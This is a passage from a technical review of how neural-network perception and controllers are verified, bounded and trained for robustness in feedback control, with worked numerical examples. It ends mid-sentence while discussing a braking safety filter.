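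The calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 880 of them for the last fifth of the cells. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues built a new image generator whose latent variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one to reduce computation, and decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. In a separate comparison with a limit of about ten hours, they verified 120 cells with a simple network whose average distance error was 0.38 m, but only 10 with a large one whose error was 0.17 m. Accuracy therefore traded off against ease of proof, though a network that is hard to verify may still be robust.

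Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee links it to a real camera.

### What each error bound assumes about the data

Dean and colleagues used a limit on the error's slope, often called a Lipschitz bound when it holds between every pair of points. This limit gives a worst-case guarantee only near the samples, as do the slope limits on learned plant models.

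Conformal prediction bounds the network's error without any assumption about slopes. The engineer measures the error on calibration images for which the true state is known, and sorts the errors by size. With 99 calibration images, the probability that the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest is at least 95%. This holds for any network, as long as the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

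The probability that an error bound holds applies to a single image, so at 20 images per second, errors may exceed a 95% bound once per second on average and a 99.9% bound once every 50 seconds. Dean and colleagues note that some measures of extreme risk need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

Feedback also undermines the assumption that the calibration data and the data seen in operation come from the same distribution. If the engineer calibrates the bound on flights with one controller and then uses that bound to design another, the new controller flies different paths and the camera records different images. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the same problem for learned models of the plant. Its method updates the controller in stages and limits how much the model error can grow at each stage, so that the guarantee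 still holds after the update. The same idea might work for perception, but the engineer would need to know how much the images change for a given change in the path.

Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each image is. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) turn this score into an error margin. One of their scores rises when the outputs of several networks with the same structure but different random starting weights disagree. They multiply each new score by the largest ratio of true error to score found in calibration data. If that ratio is 2 and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, the margin grows from 0.2 to 1 m/s, and a safety filter becomes more cautious.

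This method needs no true states during operation and no advance knowledge of how conditions will change, but the ratio isn't guaranteed to stay the same on unfamiliar images. Before calculating the ratio, Yun and Azizan also discard calibration images with unusual scores, because an image with a very low score and a noticeable error would make the margin huge. But on such an image, the network is wrong and the detector finds nothing unusual. They claim only empirical evidence of safety, from simulations of a small racing car and a four-legged robot.

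| Error bound | Assumption about the data | Strength of the bound | What can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope limit | Samples lie near every state that the plant visits | Every state within a set distance of a sample | A steeper change, or a new scene |
| Conformal prediction | New images come from the calibration distribution | A chosen share of images | A new controller, or new weather |
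| Out-of-distribution score | The score rises in step with the error | None proven | A large error with a low score |

### Combining several learned sensors

Networks that use different sensors can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, LiDAR works in the dark, where a camera is of little use, because it supplies its own light. As with conventional sensors, averaging helps most when the errors are independent. If three networks each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the standard deviation of the average's error is 0.17 m/s when the errors are independent and 0.24 m/s when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, averaging more such networks cannot reduce it below 0.21 m/s.

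Networks trained on shared data make related errors even when their sensors work on different principles. If engineers train a camera network and a LiDAR network on recordings from the same dry months, neither network has been trained on falling snow, and both may fail in the first snowstorm. If they also use the camera network's output to label the LiDAR data, the LiDAR network learns to reproduce the camera network's mistakes. The two then agree when both are wrong, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The ensemble in Yun and Azizan's method has the same weakness, because all its members are trained on one dataset.

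Training the networks on separate datasets and labels reduces this dependence. Engineers can measure what remains by recording how often the networks make large errors at the same time, including in conditions missing from the training data. A correlation measured only in ordinary conditions may underestimate the correlation in unusual ones.

Checks that don't rely on training data are also useful. In the motion-blur example, the camera reading falls while an accelerometer shows that the drone is speeding up, so comparing the two reveals the fault. Similarly, in Zhang's simulation, a vehicle requests raw LiDAR points from a nearby vehicle and compares them with its own to find false or hidden obstacles.

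### Tests on hardware

Results on physical machines are still few and small. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of Dean and colleagues to nonlinear plants. It uses a pretrained vision network to reduce each image to a few numbers, and fits an error bound that varies with the state. It then plans a path and a feedback controller together, keeping every predicted deviation inside a tube that avoids the obstacles. Because the error bound depends on the state, the planner can choose a route through places where the camera gives better information.

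A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, used this method to drive around obstacles with its onboard camera. Leeman and colleagues report that the method was safer and needed less computing time than the methods they compared it with. In simulation, they also used images of at least 512 × 512 pixels to control a car with four states and a quadrotor with ten. Their largest example, a humanoid with 59 states, used partial state measurements instead of images. The guarantee depends on error bounds that they calibrated empirically, so it could fail in a scene unlike the calibration data.

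*Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026) describes experiments in which a real quadrotor recorded images while flying a tight indoor race track. Even when the planner took the camera's view into account, software could recover a reasonable position from at most 67.6% of the sampled frames. The paper suggests that the sharp rotations needed for a fast lap may be the cause. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position during these flights, and the researchers evaluated the images afterwards. The poor frames therefore could not affect the flight, but they would have if the drone had relied on its camera.

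## Checking a neural network controller after training

A neural network can also compute the control commands directly. Engineers often train such a controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward for small errors and modest control effort. The reward usually measures average performance on the training plant and contains no term for the stability margin. A controller can therefore score well in training but become unstable on a slightly different plant.

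### High reward with almost no margin

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) showed that a trained controller can have poor margins, using a version of Doyle's plant, whose optimal controller has almost no margin. The trained controller received one noisy measurement every 0.1 s and had four adjustable numbers. Training started from 30,000 random settings of these numbers and improved each in 100 steps. The program calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so a shortage of data did not cause the poor margins.

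| Controller | Average cost | Actuator gains that keep the loop stable | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (LQG) | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Trained | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The trained controller performs only about 8% worse than the optimal one on the control objective, but an actuator 1.1% too strong destabilises it. More thorough training would bring it closer to the optimal controller, which has even smaller stability margins.

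Random disturbances do not act like model error, and making them stronger during training reduces the margins further on this plant. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied each command by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random from a range of up to ±40%. A controller that is unstable for many of these gains receives a very poor average reward, so training moves away from it. As they widened the range, both the disk margin and the value of the cost function rose.

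The same pattern appeared on a simplified flexible aircraft. In 25 training runs without perturbations, the costs differed by at most 13%, but the gain increase guaranteed by the disk margin ranged from 1.3% to 31%. An engineer can therefore tell little about robustness from the reward alone. Training with random gains does not prove a margin either, and it leaves out other errors such as delay, so the engineer still has to check the finished controller.

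These controllers were linear, so standard formulas gave their margins. A neural network is nonlinear, because each neuron passes its input through a curved or kinked activation function. One common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off at ±1. A network with one neuron is enough to compare the available checks. Take the unstable plant from the saturation example, dx/dt = x + u, with the controller

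u = −2 tanh x

The command overcomes the instability as long as 2 tanh |x| exceeds |x|, which holds up to |x| = 1.915. The state returns to zero if |x| starts below this limit and grows without bound if it starts above.

### Linearising at the operating point

Near zero, tanh x is almost equal to x, so the controller acts like u = −2x from the saturation example and tolerates either a loss of up to half of its gain or a delay of up to 0.60 s.

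Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied this check to networks that fly a simulated quadcopter in two dimensions. For a plant dx/dt = f(x, u) and a network u = N(x), the linearised loop has the matrix

A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x)

evaluated at the equilibrium. Software can calculate the network's derivatives with the same automatic differentiation that it uses for training. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, small deviations die away. To find the critical delay, Izzo and colleagues delayed only the network's term and looked for the shortest delay at which an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. They used smooth activation functions, because the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero, has no derivative at its kink.

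The size of A depends only on the plant, so the check takes little computation even for large networks. Engineers can also apply disk margins and μ to the linearised loop. However, the result holds only in a neighbourhood of unknown size around the operating point. Linearisation gives identical results for u = −2 tanh x and u = −2x, although only the second controller stabilises the plant from every starting state. Repeating the check at many operating points does not cover the motion between them.

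### Bounding the network's gain

The small-gain theorem applies to deviations of any size. Suppose a network takes the spinning satellite's two commands and adds a correction to them. The loop is stable with the original controller if the network's gain is below 0.0995, and with the redesigned controller if the gain is below 1.

The simplest bound on the gain comes from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies the activation function. The matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Neither tanh nor ReLU can lengthen a vector, so if the layers have no constant offsets, the network's gain is at most the product of the norms. Three layers of norm 0.4 give a bound of 0.4³ = 0.064, which is within the limit for either controller. The remaining margin can cover actuator errors of up to 3.3% with the original controller and 88% with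 the redesigned one.

A network with three layers of norm 1.5 has a product of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and fails the test with both controllers, but the loop may still be stable. The network's true gain equals this product only if every layer lengthens the signal as much as it can. If the first layer passes on only one of the two signals and the second layer only the other, the output is always zero. Even a true gain of 3.4 can be harmless. If the network added 3.4 times each command to that command, both actuator gains would rise together and the satellite would stay stable.

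For networks with constant offsets, engineers use a Lipschitz bound on the slope instead. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to tighten this bound. LipSDP solves one optimisation problem for the whole network and often gives a tight bound, but it needs too much memory for deep networks. ECLipsE solves a small problem for each layer, so its memory use does not grow with depth. Its faster variants replace these problems with formulas but usually give looser bounds.

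The one-neuron controller fails the test. Its command is −2x plus a remainder of 2(x − tanh x). The linear part of the loop has a gain of 1, but the remainder's gain approaches 2 for large x. The failure is correct because the loop is unstable for large x. For |x| up to 1.5, the remainder's gain is at most 0.79, which would pass the test, but using that figure requires a proof that |x| stays within 1.5.

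### Replacing each neuron with an inequality

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, supply such a proof by combining a Lyapunov function with a quadratic constraint for each neuron. For inputs z between −1.5 and 1.5, the output w = tanh z lies between the lines 0.603z and z, and so

(w − 0.603z)(z − w) ≥ 0

In the example z = x, and V = x²/2 changes at the rate

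dV/dt = x² − 2xw ≤ (1 − 2 × 0.603)x² = −0.207x²

V decreases, so x never leaves the range in which the inequality is valid. The proof covers starting states up to 1.5, but the true limit is 1.915.

The same calculation shows that robustness to a weakened actuator increases as the region shrinks. If the actuator delivers only a fraction m of the command, V still falls when 2 × 0.603 × m exceeds 1, so the actuator can lose up to 17% of its strength. If the region is limited to |x| ≤ 1, the lower line has a slope of 0.762 and the actuator can lose up to 34%.

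For a larger network, the engineer first assumes a range for the inputs to the first layer. Interval arithmetic carries this range through the network and gives two slopes for every neuron. Software then searches for a matrix P and one nonnegative multiplier per neuron such that xᵀPx falls whenever all the constraints hold. This search is a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. A further inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the assumed range. Additional quadratic constraints represent errors in the plant model.

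Yin and colleagues tested two simulated systems, each with a trained network of 64 tanh neurons in two layers. One was a pendulum with two states and a torque limit. They treated the difference between the pendulum's angle and its sine as an uncertainty, valid for angles of up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees). The other was a car with four states, steered while travelling at 28 m/s. The proof for the car allowed for any stable linear error at the steering input with a gain of up to 0.1. It covered only a straight road, although training had included curves.

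For the car, they also added constraints on how each neuron's output can change between time steps. The determinant they use to compare regions became 3.4 times as large. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of that determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the proven region grew by a factor of about 1.9.

The matrix in this inequality grows with the total number of neurons. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues could solve a full inequality of this kind for 60 layers of 50 neurons each, but not for 80 such layers. Their reduced method uses a fast Lipschitz calculation to choose the multipliers for all layers except the last. It then solves an inequality whose size depends only on the plant, its uncertainty and the last two layers. Unlike the small-gain test, the reduced method keeps some information about how the plant and the network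 interact.

They compared the methods by the upper bound each could prove on the incremental gain, which is the largest ratio of the difference between two runs' outputs to the difference between their disturbances. A smaller bound is better.

| System | Full inequality | Reduced inequality | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 60 layers | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| Five-state plant, 60 layers | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
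| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking, 3 layers | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In the docking example, the plant has four states, and a network with two layers of 256 neurons and two outputs corrects a linear controller. Each thruster's gain may be wrong by 5%. The reduced method performs nearly as well as the full one and considerably better than small gain. The other examples are synthetic, and 5,000 layers is far more than the controllers here need. The plants are also linear and have at most five states, so the results show progress with large networks but not with complicated machines.

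These bounds apply to all states, but they concern differences between runs. Wang and colleagues prove that any two runs converge to each other when there are no disturbances, but in one of their examples the runs never settle at a fixed point because the uncertain component changes over time. If one run settles, all of them do. When the reduced method finds no proof, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the loop is unstable.

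### Checking a Lyapunov function box by box

An ellipsoid may cover only a small part of the region from which the controller works. Engineers can instead train a second network as the Lyapunov function V, whose level sets can take other shapes, and then verify that V falls throughout a region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on functions built from networks and ordinary arithmetic.

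In the one-neuron example, V = x²/2 falls for positive x if 2 tanh x − x is positive. To prove that this expression is positive for x between 0.1 and 1.5, we can use interval arithmetic, which subtracts the largest value of x, 1.5, from the smallest value of 2 tanh x, 0.2. The resulting lower bound of −1.3 is inconclusive. Halving the interval, and halving again any piece whose bound is still inconclusive, proves the claim with six pieces.

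Linear bounds can prove that the expression is positive without splitting the range from 0.1 to 1.5. On this range, tanh x lies above the straight line that joins its endpoints, and replacing tanh x with this line gives a lower bound that rises from 0.10 to 0.31.

α,β-CROWN bounds every activation function between two lines in this way and combines the lines from the output back to the input. Where the result is inconclusive, it splits the box of states and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also searches for states that violate the condition, so it can return "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown".

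For a controller that acts in time steps, Li and colleagues check that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so x lies outside the region for which the engineer claims stability.
- The next state is still in the box, and V has fallen by at least a fraction κ.

If V is also zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, every run that starts with V below ρ converges to the equilibrium. With a bounded disturbance, the next value of V may be as large as (1 − κ)V + ν, where ν limits the disturbance's effect. For κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, if V starts at or below 0.2, it stays at or below 0.2, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. The program treats the disturbance as an extra input to the function it bounds.

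Uncertain plant parameters can also be extra inputs. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both depend on these parameters, and estimates a region of attraction that holds for the whole parameter set. The controller needs the parameter values during operation, so it does not replace a fixed controller when those values can't be measured.

These checks have become much faster. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report verifying continuous-time systems 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an established solver for nonlinear inequalities. Their regions of attraction were also 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods, and they attribute this increase to better training.

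*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares its verification method with dReal. dReal failed to finish within an hour in two of four trials with a pendulum and three of four with a third-order system. The paper's method verified the pendulum in every trial. For a SCARA arm, a type of industrial robot, it used interval bounds on the networks' derivatives to reduce computing time.

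The number of states remains the main obstacle, as it was when sampling perception errors. Dividing each of a drone's twelve states into ten intervals gives a trillion boxes. Splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive avoids most of these boxes, but each disturbance or uncertain parameter adds another dimension to split.

| Check | What it proves | Region | Model error covered | Largest example here |
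|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | Small deviations die away | Unknown neighbourhood of one point | Linear errors within the margins | Two-dimensional quadcopter |
| Gain bound | Disturbances have a bounded effect | All states | Errors within the unused gain | Five states, 5,000 layers |
| Quadratic constraints | Runs converge | An ellipsoid, or all states | Errors described by quadratic constraints | Five states, 60 layers (full) or 5,000 (reduced) |
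| Branch and bound | V falls along every run | A level set of V inside a box | Bounded disturbances and parameters | SCARA arm |

### Gaps between the proof and the machine

A proof in continuous time assumes that the controller updates its command constantly, but a digital controller holds each command until the next update. For example, the plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −kx is stable in continuous time for any k above 1. If the controller updates every 0.5 s, the exact upper limit on k is 4.08. The common approximation x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(x(t) + u(t)) gives a limit of 5, so k = 4.5 would pass the check even though the deviation grows by 27% at each update. At the 0.02 s step that Yin and colleagues used, the exact and approximate limits are 100 and 101, so the approximation matters much less.

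Solvers for matrix inequalities may also accept an inequality that is slightly violated, because they stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. Yin and colleagues guard against this by requiring a margin of 10⁻⁶ or by checking the inequality again afterwards.

Lyapunov checks have a related difficulty at the equilibrium, where V stops falling and no strict inequality can hold. In the interval calculation above, each piece can extend down to only about half its upper end, so no finite number of pieces reaches zero. Verifiers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood or accept a small violation. One example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses κ = 0.1 and lets V exceed its required value by 10⁻⁶ at each step. V might then settle at 10⁻⁵ instead of zero, which for V = x² means a deviation of about 0.003. A deviation this small is usually harmless, but the check no longer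 proves convergence to the equilibrium. The proof also applies only to the weights that the engineer verified, so it does not cover the rounded weights that result if the flight computer stores fewer digits.

The largest gap in the check is usually the plant model. The check of u = −2 tanh x for states between 0.1 and 1.5 assumed an exact actuator. With an actuator 20% too weak, every run that starts above 1.43 diverges, including some that the check had approved. In the car example, the allowance for steering error does not cover worn tyres or a wet road, because tyre grip also changes how the car moves when nobody is steering. Adding grip to the uncertainty set would make the inequality larger and probably shrink the proven region.

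## Training a neural network controller under a robustness requirement

If a check after training fails or returns "unknown", the engineer has to train again without knowing whether the next network will pass. Several procedures avoid this by building the robustness requirement into training.

### Training on random plants

Domain randomisation is a common way to make a trained controller more robust. For each training run, the simulator draws the plant's parameters at random from chosen ranges, so a high reward requires good average performance across those ranges. For example, Venkataraman and Seiler used random actuator gains to widen the disk margin.

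This method samples only part of the uncertainty set. With the original satellite controller and actuator errors of up to 10%, only about one random satellite in 40,000 is unstable, so 10,000 training runs have a 78% chance of including none. Even if a run did include one, the instability would usually grow too slowly to lower the reward much within a few seconds. Because training maximizes the average reward, it can also produce a controller that performs better on common plants but fails on rare ones.

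Domain randomisation needs only a simulator, so engineers can use it on plants with too many states for the available proofs.

### Projecting onto controllers with a certified margin

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, enforce a disk margin throughout training. For example, suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + u, the controller is u = −kx with k as its only trained parameter, and the required disk margin is 0.353. This margin guarantees stability for gain changes of 3 dB in either direction or phase changes of 20 degrees, and for this plant it requires k to be at least 1.43. If a training step lowers k from 1.6 to 1.3 to save control effort, a projection step raises it to 1.43 before training continues.

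For a network, each round has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary reinforcement learning step.
2. Search for a Lyapunov function that proves the margin for the new network, with quadratic constraints standing in for the neurons and the actuator error. If one exists, keep the network.
3. Otherwise, replace the network with a nearby one for which the proof holds.

The third step is difficult because the matrix inequality multiplies the network's weights by the unknown Lyapunov matrix, so searching for both together is not convex. Junnarkar and colleagues change variables to make the search convex, fixing only the multiplier for the actuator error. They then keep the resulting certificate and find the closest network that satisfies it.

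They tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible one-metre rod, with a sensor that measures the position of the rod's tip. The reward, at most 4,000, favoured small deviations and low control effort. Averaged over three training runs, two kinds of network without a guarantee each scored about 3,000. A network with a certified margin of 3 dB and 20 degrees scored about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same certified margin scored about 1,500. The guarantee reduced the network's reward by about a quarter. The linear controller was trained the same way, so a better one with this margin may exist.

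The certificate applies to a rigid model with two states, but the simulated rod bends and has four. Given the published dimensions and the usual stiffness of steel, the flexible rod lies outside the certified disk above about 130 rad/s. At its resonance near 244 rad/s, it responds 32 times as strongly as the rigid model, while the disk allows a factor of at most 1.43. The guarantee therefore does not cover the simulated rod, although the network performed well on it. The flexible model is also linear, so an engineer could try to certify the margin on it directly.

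### Training against counterexamples

A search can find failures that random sampling misses. For the satellite, it can look for actuator errors e₁ and e₂ that make the stability expression 1 + e₁ + e₂ + 101e₁e₂ negative. Starting from errors of 5% and −2%, a program that repeatedly moves each error in the direction that lowers this expression soon reaches the unstable combination of 10% and −10%.

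*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses such a search to train a controller together with a function V, which plays the role of a Lyapunov function. In each round, the program draws random states, disturbances and model errors, moves some of them towards violating the proof's conditions, and adjusts both networks to remove the violations it finds. Another term in the training objective rewards a larger region. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN searches for the largest level set of V on which the conditions hold everywhere. The guarantee comes from this final check, so a counterexample that training missed cannot invalidate it.

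The test plant was a simulated pendulum balanced upright by a motor just strong enough to hold it horizontal. One experiment applied a disturbance torque of up to 10% of the motor's limit to the pendulum, and the other assumed the motor's torque could be wrong by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed, in rad²/s.

| Controller and method of proof | With the disturbance | With the motor error |
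|---|---|---|
| Initial controller, matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Initial controller, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Initial controller, trained V, α,β-CROWN | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Trained controller and V, α,β-CROWN | 12.5 | 8.1 |

Junnarkar and colleagues report certified regions up to 78 times as large as those from the matrix inequality (12.5 versus 0.16). Most of that increase came from changing the verifier, which alone enlarged the region by a factor of 51 because the matrix inequality replaces the pendulum's sine and the motor's limit with loose bounds. Training then enlarged it by a further factor of 1.5. With the motor error, the total increase was about a factor of 10, of which training contributed a factor of 1.35. The better results took 32 and 115 minutes to compute, compared with about two seconds for the matrix inequality.

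The certified limit of 100 on the disturbance gain in the first experiment was also loose. It would allow a steady torque of 0.075 N m to cause a deviation of 7.5, on a scale that combines radians and radians per second. The same guarantee also ensures that the pendulum never leaves the region, which is more useful.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) apply counterexample training to a plant whose equations contain known terms with unknown coefficients. When the data contain errors, their conditions must hold for every set of coefficients consistent with the data. They prove stability in a small ball around the equilibrium from the linearised system and use the verifier only outside the ball, because verifiers have difficulty near the equilibrium.

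### Controllers that are stable by construction

Another approach searches only among controllers that cannot destabilise the nominal model. It requires a controller that already works and a model that predicts the next measurement. Take the plant

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

with the base controller u = −0.7x. The model predicts 1.2x + u, so the prediction error is exactly w, whatever the controller did. A network can now turn past prediction errors into an extra command q, which gives

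x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + q(t) + w(t)

Because q does not affect the network's input, adding the network does not create a new feedback loop. Any stable network keeps x bounded. For example, if w stays within 0.1 and q within 1, x settles within 2.2 of zero.

This structure is called the Youla parametrisation, and the added component is called Q. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) dates the parametrisation to the late 1970s and lists the lack of flexible, stable nonlinear choices for Q among the main obstacles to using the parametrisation more widely. Recurrent equilibrium networks, which have internal memory, supply such choices. Their formulas guarantee stability for every setting of the trainable parameters, just as writing a = tanh θ keeps a single memory cell q(t+1) = aq(t) stable by holding a between −1 and 1 for every θ. Engineers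 can therefore train the network by ordinary gradient descent, without a projection or a stability check. Wang and Manchester (2021) combined these networks with the Youla parametrisation in *Youla-REN*.

Stability then no longer depends on the reward, which helps when training is too short to reveal a slow instability, or when the reward measures something like energy use and does not penalise deviations. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) reports that, for a linear plant, this structure can represent every stabilising nonlinear controller, where stabilising means that runs with the same inputs converge and small input changes have limited effects.

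An error in the model restores the loop that the structure removed. If the actuator in the example is 20% too strong, the prediction error becomes w + 0.2u, which depends on q. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable for every constant actuator error of up to 20% if the gain of Q is below 3.1. The engineer therefore has to limit Q's gain as well as keep Q stable, and recurrent equilibrium networks allow both.

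Nonlinear plants can weaken the guarantee even when the model is exact. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if sensors measure only part of the state and unknown disturbances act on the plant, two runs with slightly different disturbances may not stay close. The response to known inputs is still well behaved, and unknown disturbances still have a bounded effect.

### Imitating a robust predictive controller

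Robust predictive control comes with a guarantee, but the controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A neural network trained to copy the controller's commands is much faster. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) treat the copying error as a disturbance at the actuator. They design the predictive controller to tolerate any such error up to ε, then train a network whose error stays below ε.

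The bound on the network's error uses the same argument as the slope limits on learned plant models. Suppose that the network matches the controller to within ε₀ at the training states, and that the outputs of the controller and the network change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. The error stays below ε if every state lies within

δ = (ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂)

of a training state. The test plant was a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. With ε = 0.05, which is 10% of the actuator's range, ε₀ = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, the distance δ is 0.006. Covering the operating region at this spacing took 6.4 million training states.

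In 100 simulated runs, neither controller violated a limit, and the network reduced the average computing time from 20.7 to 0.59 ms, a factor of 35. The network's largest error was 0.0009, less than a fiftieth of the allowed error. Certifying a tighter bound would require many more samples, however. Lowering ε to 0.02 with the same ε₀ would divide δ by four and multiply the number of samples by 256, to 1.6 billion. Halving δ multiplies the number of samples by 16 for the reactor and by 4,096 for a drone with twelve states.

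The certificate also depends on L₁, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from the controller's slope at 10,000 states, so a steeper slope elsewhere would invalidate the bound. The theorem requires each state and its nearby training state to lie in the same smooth region of the control law, which dense sampling alone does not ensure.

Allowing for the copying error also narrows the range of states the plan can use. The method does not use the feedback correction of tube-based predictive control, so the allowance can grow with every step of the plan. In a second example, with a drone moving vertically, the allowance for a 30-step plan removed 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted velocity range.

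### Why imitation errors can compound

Training a network on an expert's commands often gives much weaker results than the reactor example suggests. The earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), now without disturbances, illustrates this. If the expert uses u = −0.7x and all demonstrations stay within 0.01 of zero, a network that always outputs zero makes an error of at most 0.007 on the data. But when this network controls the plant, a deviation of 0.01 grows by 20% per step and would reach 14.7 after 40 steps. If the network's error were at most 0.007 at every state, not only those in the data, x would settle within 0.014 of zero.

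This plant is unstable without control, so the growth is unsurprising. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that it can happen even when the plant is stable without control and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In the paper's examples, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator in operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

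The proof uses two plants with two experts. Each expert stabilises its own plant but destabilises the other, and the demonstrations do not show which plant the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe, because both plants are stable, but it would not imitate the expert. A smooth controller that imitates either expert well enough destabilises one of the plants.

Alsmeier and colleagues avoid this result through two assumptions. They know the plant's equations, so they can design an expert with a stated tolerance for error. They can also query that expert at any state, which lets them bound the error throughout the operating region. Simchowitz and colleagues instead assume that the learner does not know the plant and sees only states that the expert visited. They also prove that simple imitation works, with limited compounding of errors, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around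 the expert's usual path. Demonstrations from a human driver who rarely leaves the centre of the lane do not meet this condition.

The negative result also does not cover some popular robot-learning methods, such as action chunking, which executes several predicted commands in a row before using a new measurement. In simulations of a difficult stable plant, Simchowitz and colleagues found that action chunking reduced the compounding of errors, although sending no commands eventually did better than every learned controller. Without feedback during a chunk, errors have time to decay if the plant is stable but would grow if it is unstable.

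### When a network beats a linear controller

On a linear plant with a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and no actuator limits, a network can at most match the LQG controller, which is linear. A network can outperform it only if at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. The flexible rod's reward, for example, did not correspond to a quadratic cost, because the penalty for effort levelled off and short, strong pushes therefore incurred a relatively small penalty.

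Actuator limits are another. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study the plant

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), with |u| ≤ 1

starting at a random point between −1 and 1. They require the linear controller never to command more than the limit. Its slope can then be at most 1 in size, so the best first step halves the deviation. A network with two ReLU neurons can instead use the slope 1.5 and level off at the limit. It brings x to zero in one step from any start within 2/3, and in two steps from the rest. Its expected sum of squared deviations is 0.361, whereas every permitted linear controller, even one with memory, has a sum of at least 0.417. If effort also carries a cost of r times u², the proof of an advantage holds only for r below 0.195.

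This network is a linear controller with its output clipped at the limit. An engineer would get the same performance without training by letting the linear controller saturate. The result shows that saturation is valuable, but it is weaker evidence for neural networks in general.

The two controllers respect the same actuator limit but have different stability margins. Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave robustness margins to future work, but a short calculation gives them for this plant. If the actuator delivers m times the command, the linear controller with slope 1 brings every starting state between −1 and 1 to zero for m between 0.5 and 2.5, while the network does so only for m between 0.5 and 1.67. Requiring the clipped controller to work over the linear controller's full range of m would limit its slope to 1. It would then never reach the actuator's limit from these starting states, so the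 two controllers would be identical.

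## Overriding an unsafe command during operation

The proofs described so far become impractical for large networks that read camera images and choose a robot's actions. Engineers can leave such a network unverified if a simpler component, the safety filter, checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces any that could lead to a violation. The proof then concerns the filter, so engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) caution in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

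### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a learned policy drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the limit is that the car must not touch it. When the car is 5 m away, it still meets the limit, but no command can prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to keep the car in a smaller set of states, called the safe set, from which the brakes can stop it in time.

On a dry road, the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² and it stops within 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 m. If worn tyres or rain can reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car may need 50 m, and the guarantee has to use this figure. The distance sensor may also read 2 m too far, and the brakes respond 0.2 s late, during which the car travels another 4 m. The filter must therefore start braking at a measured distance of at least 56 m. At any speed v, the condition is

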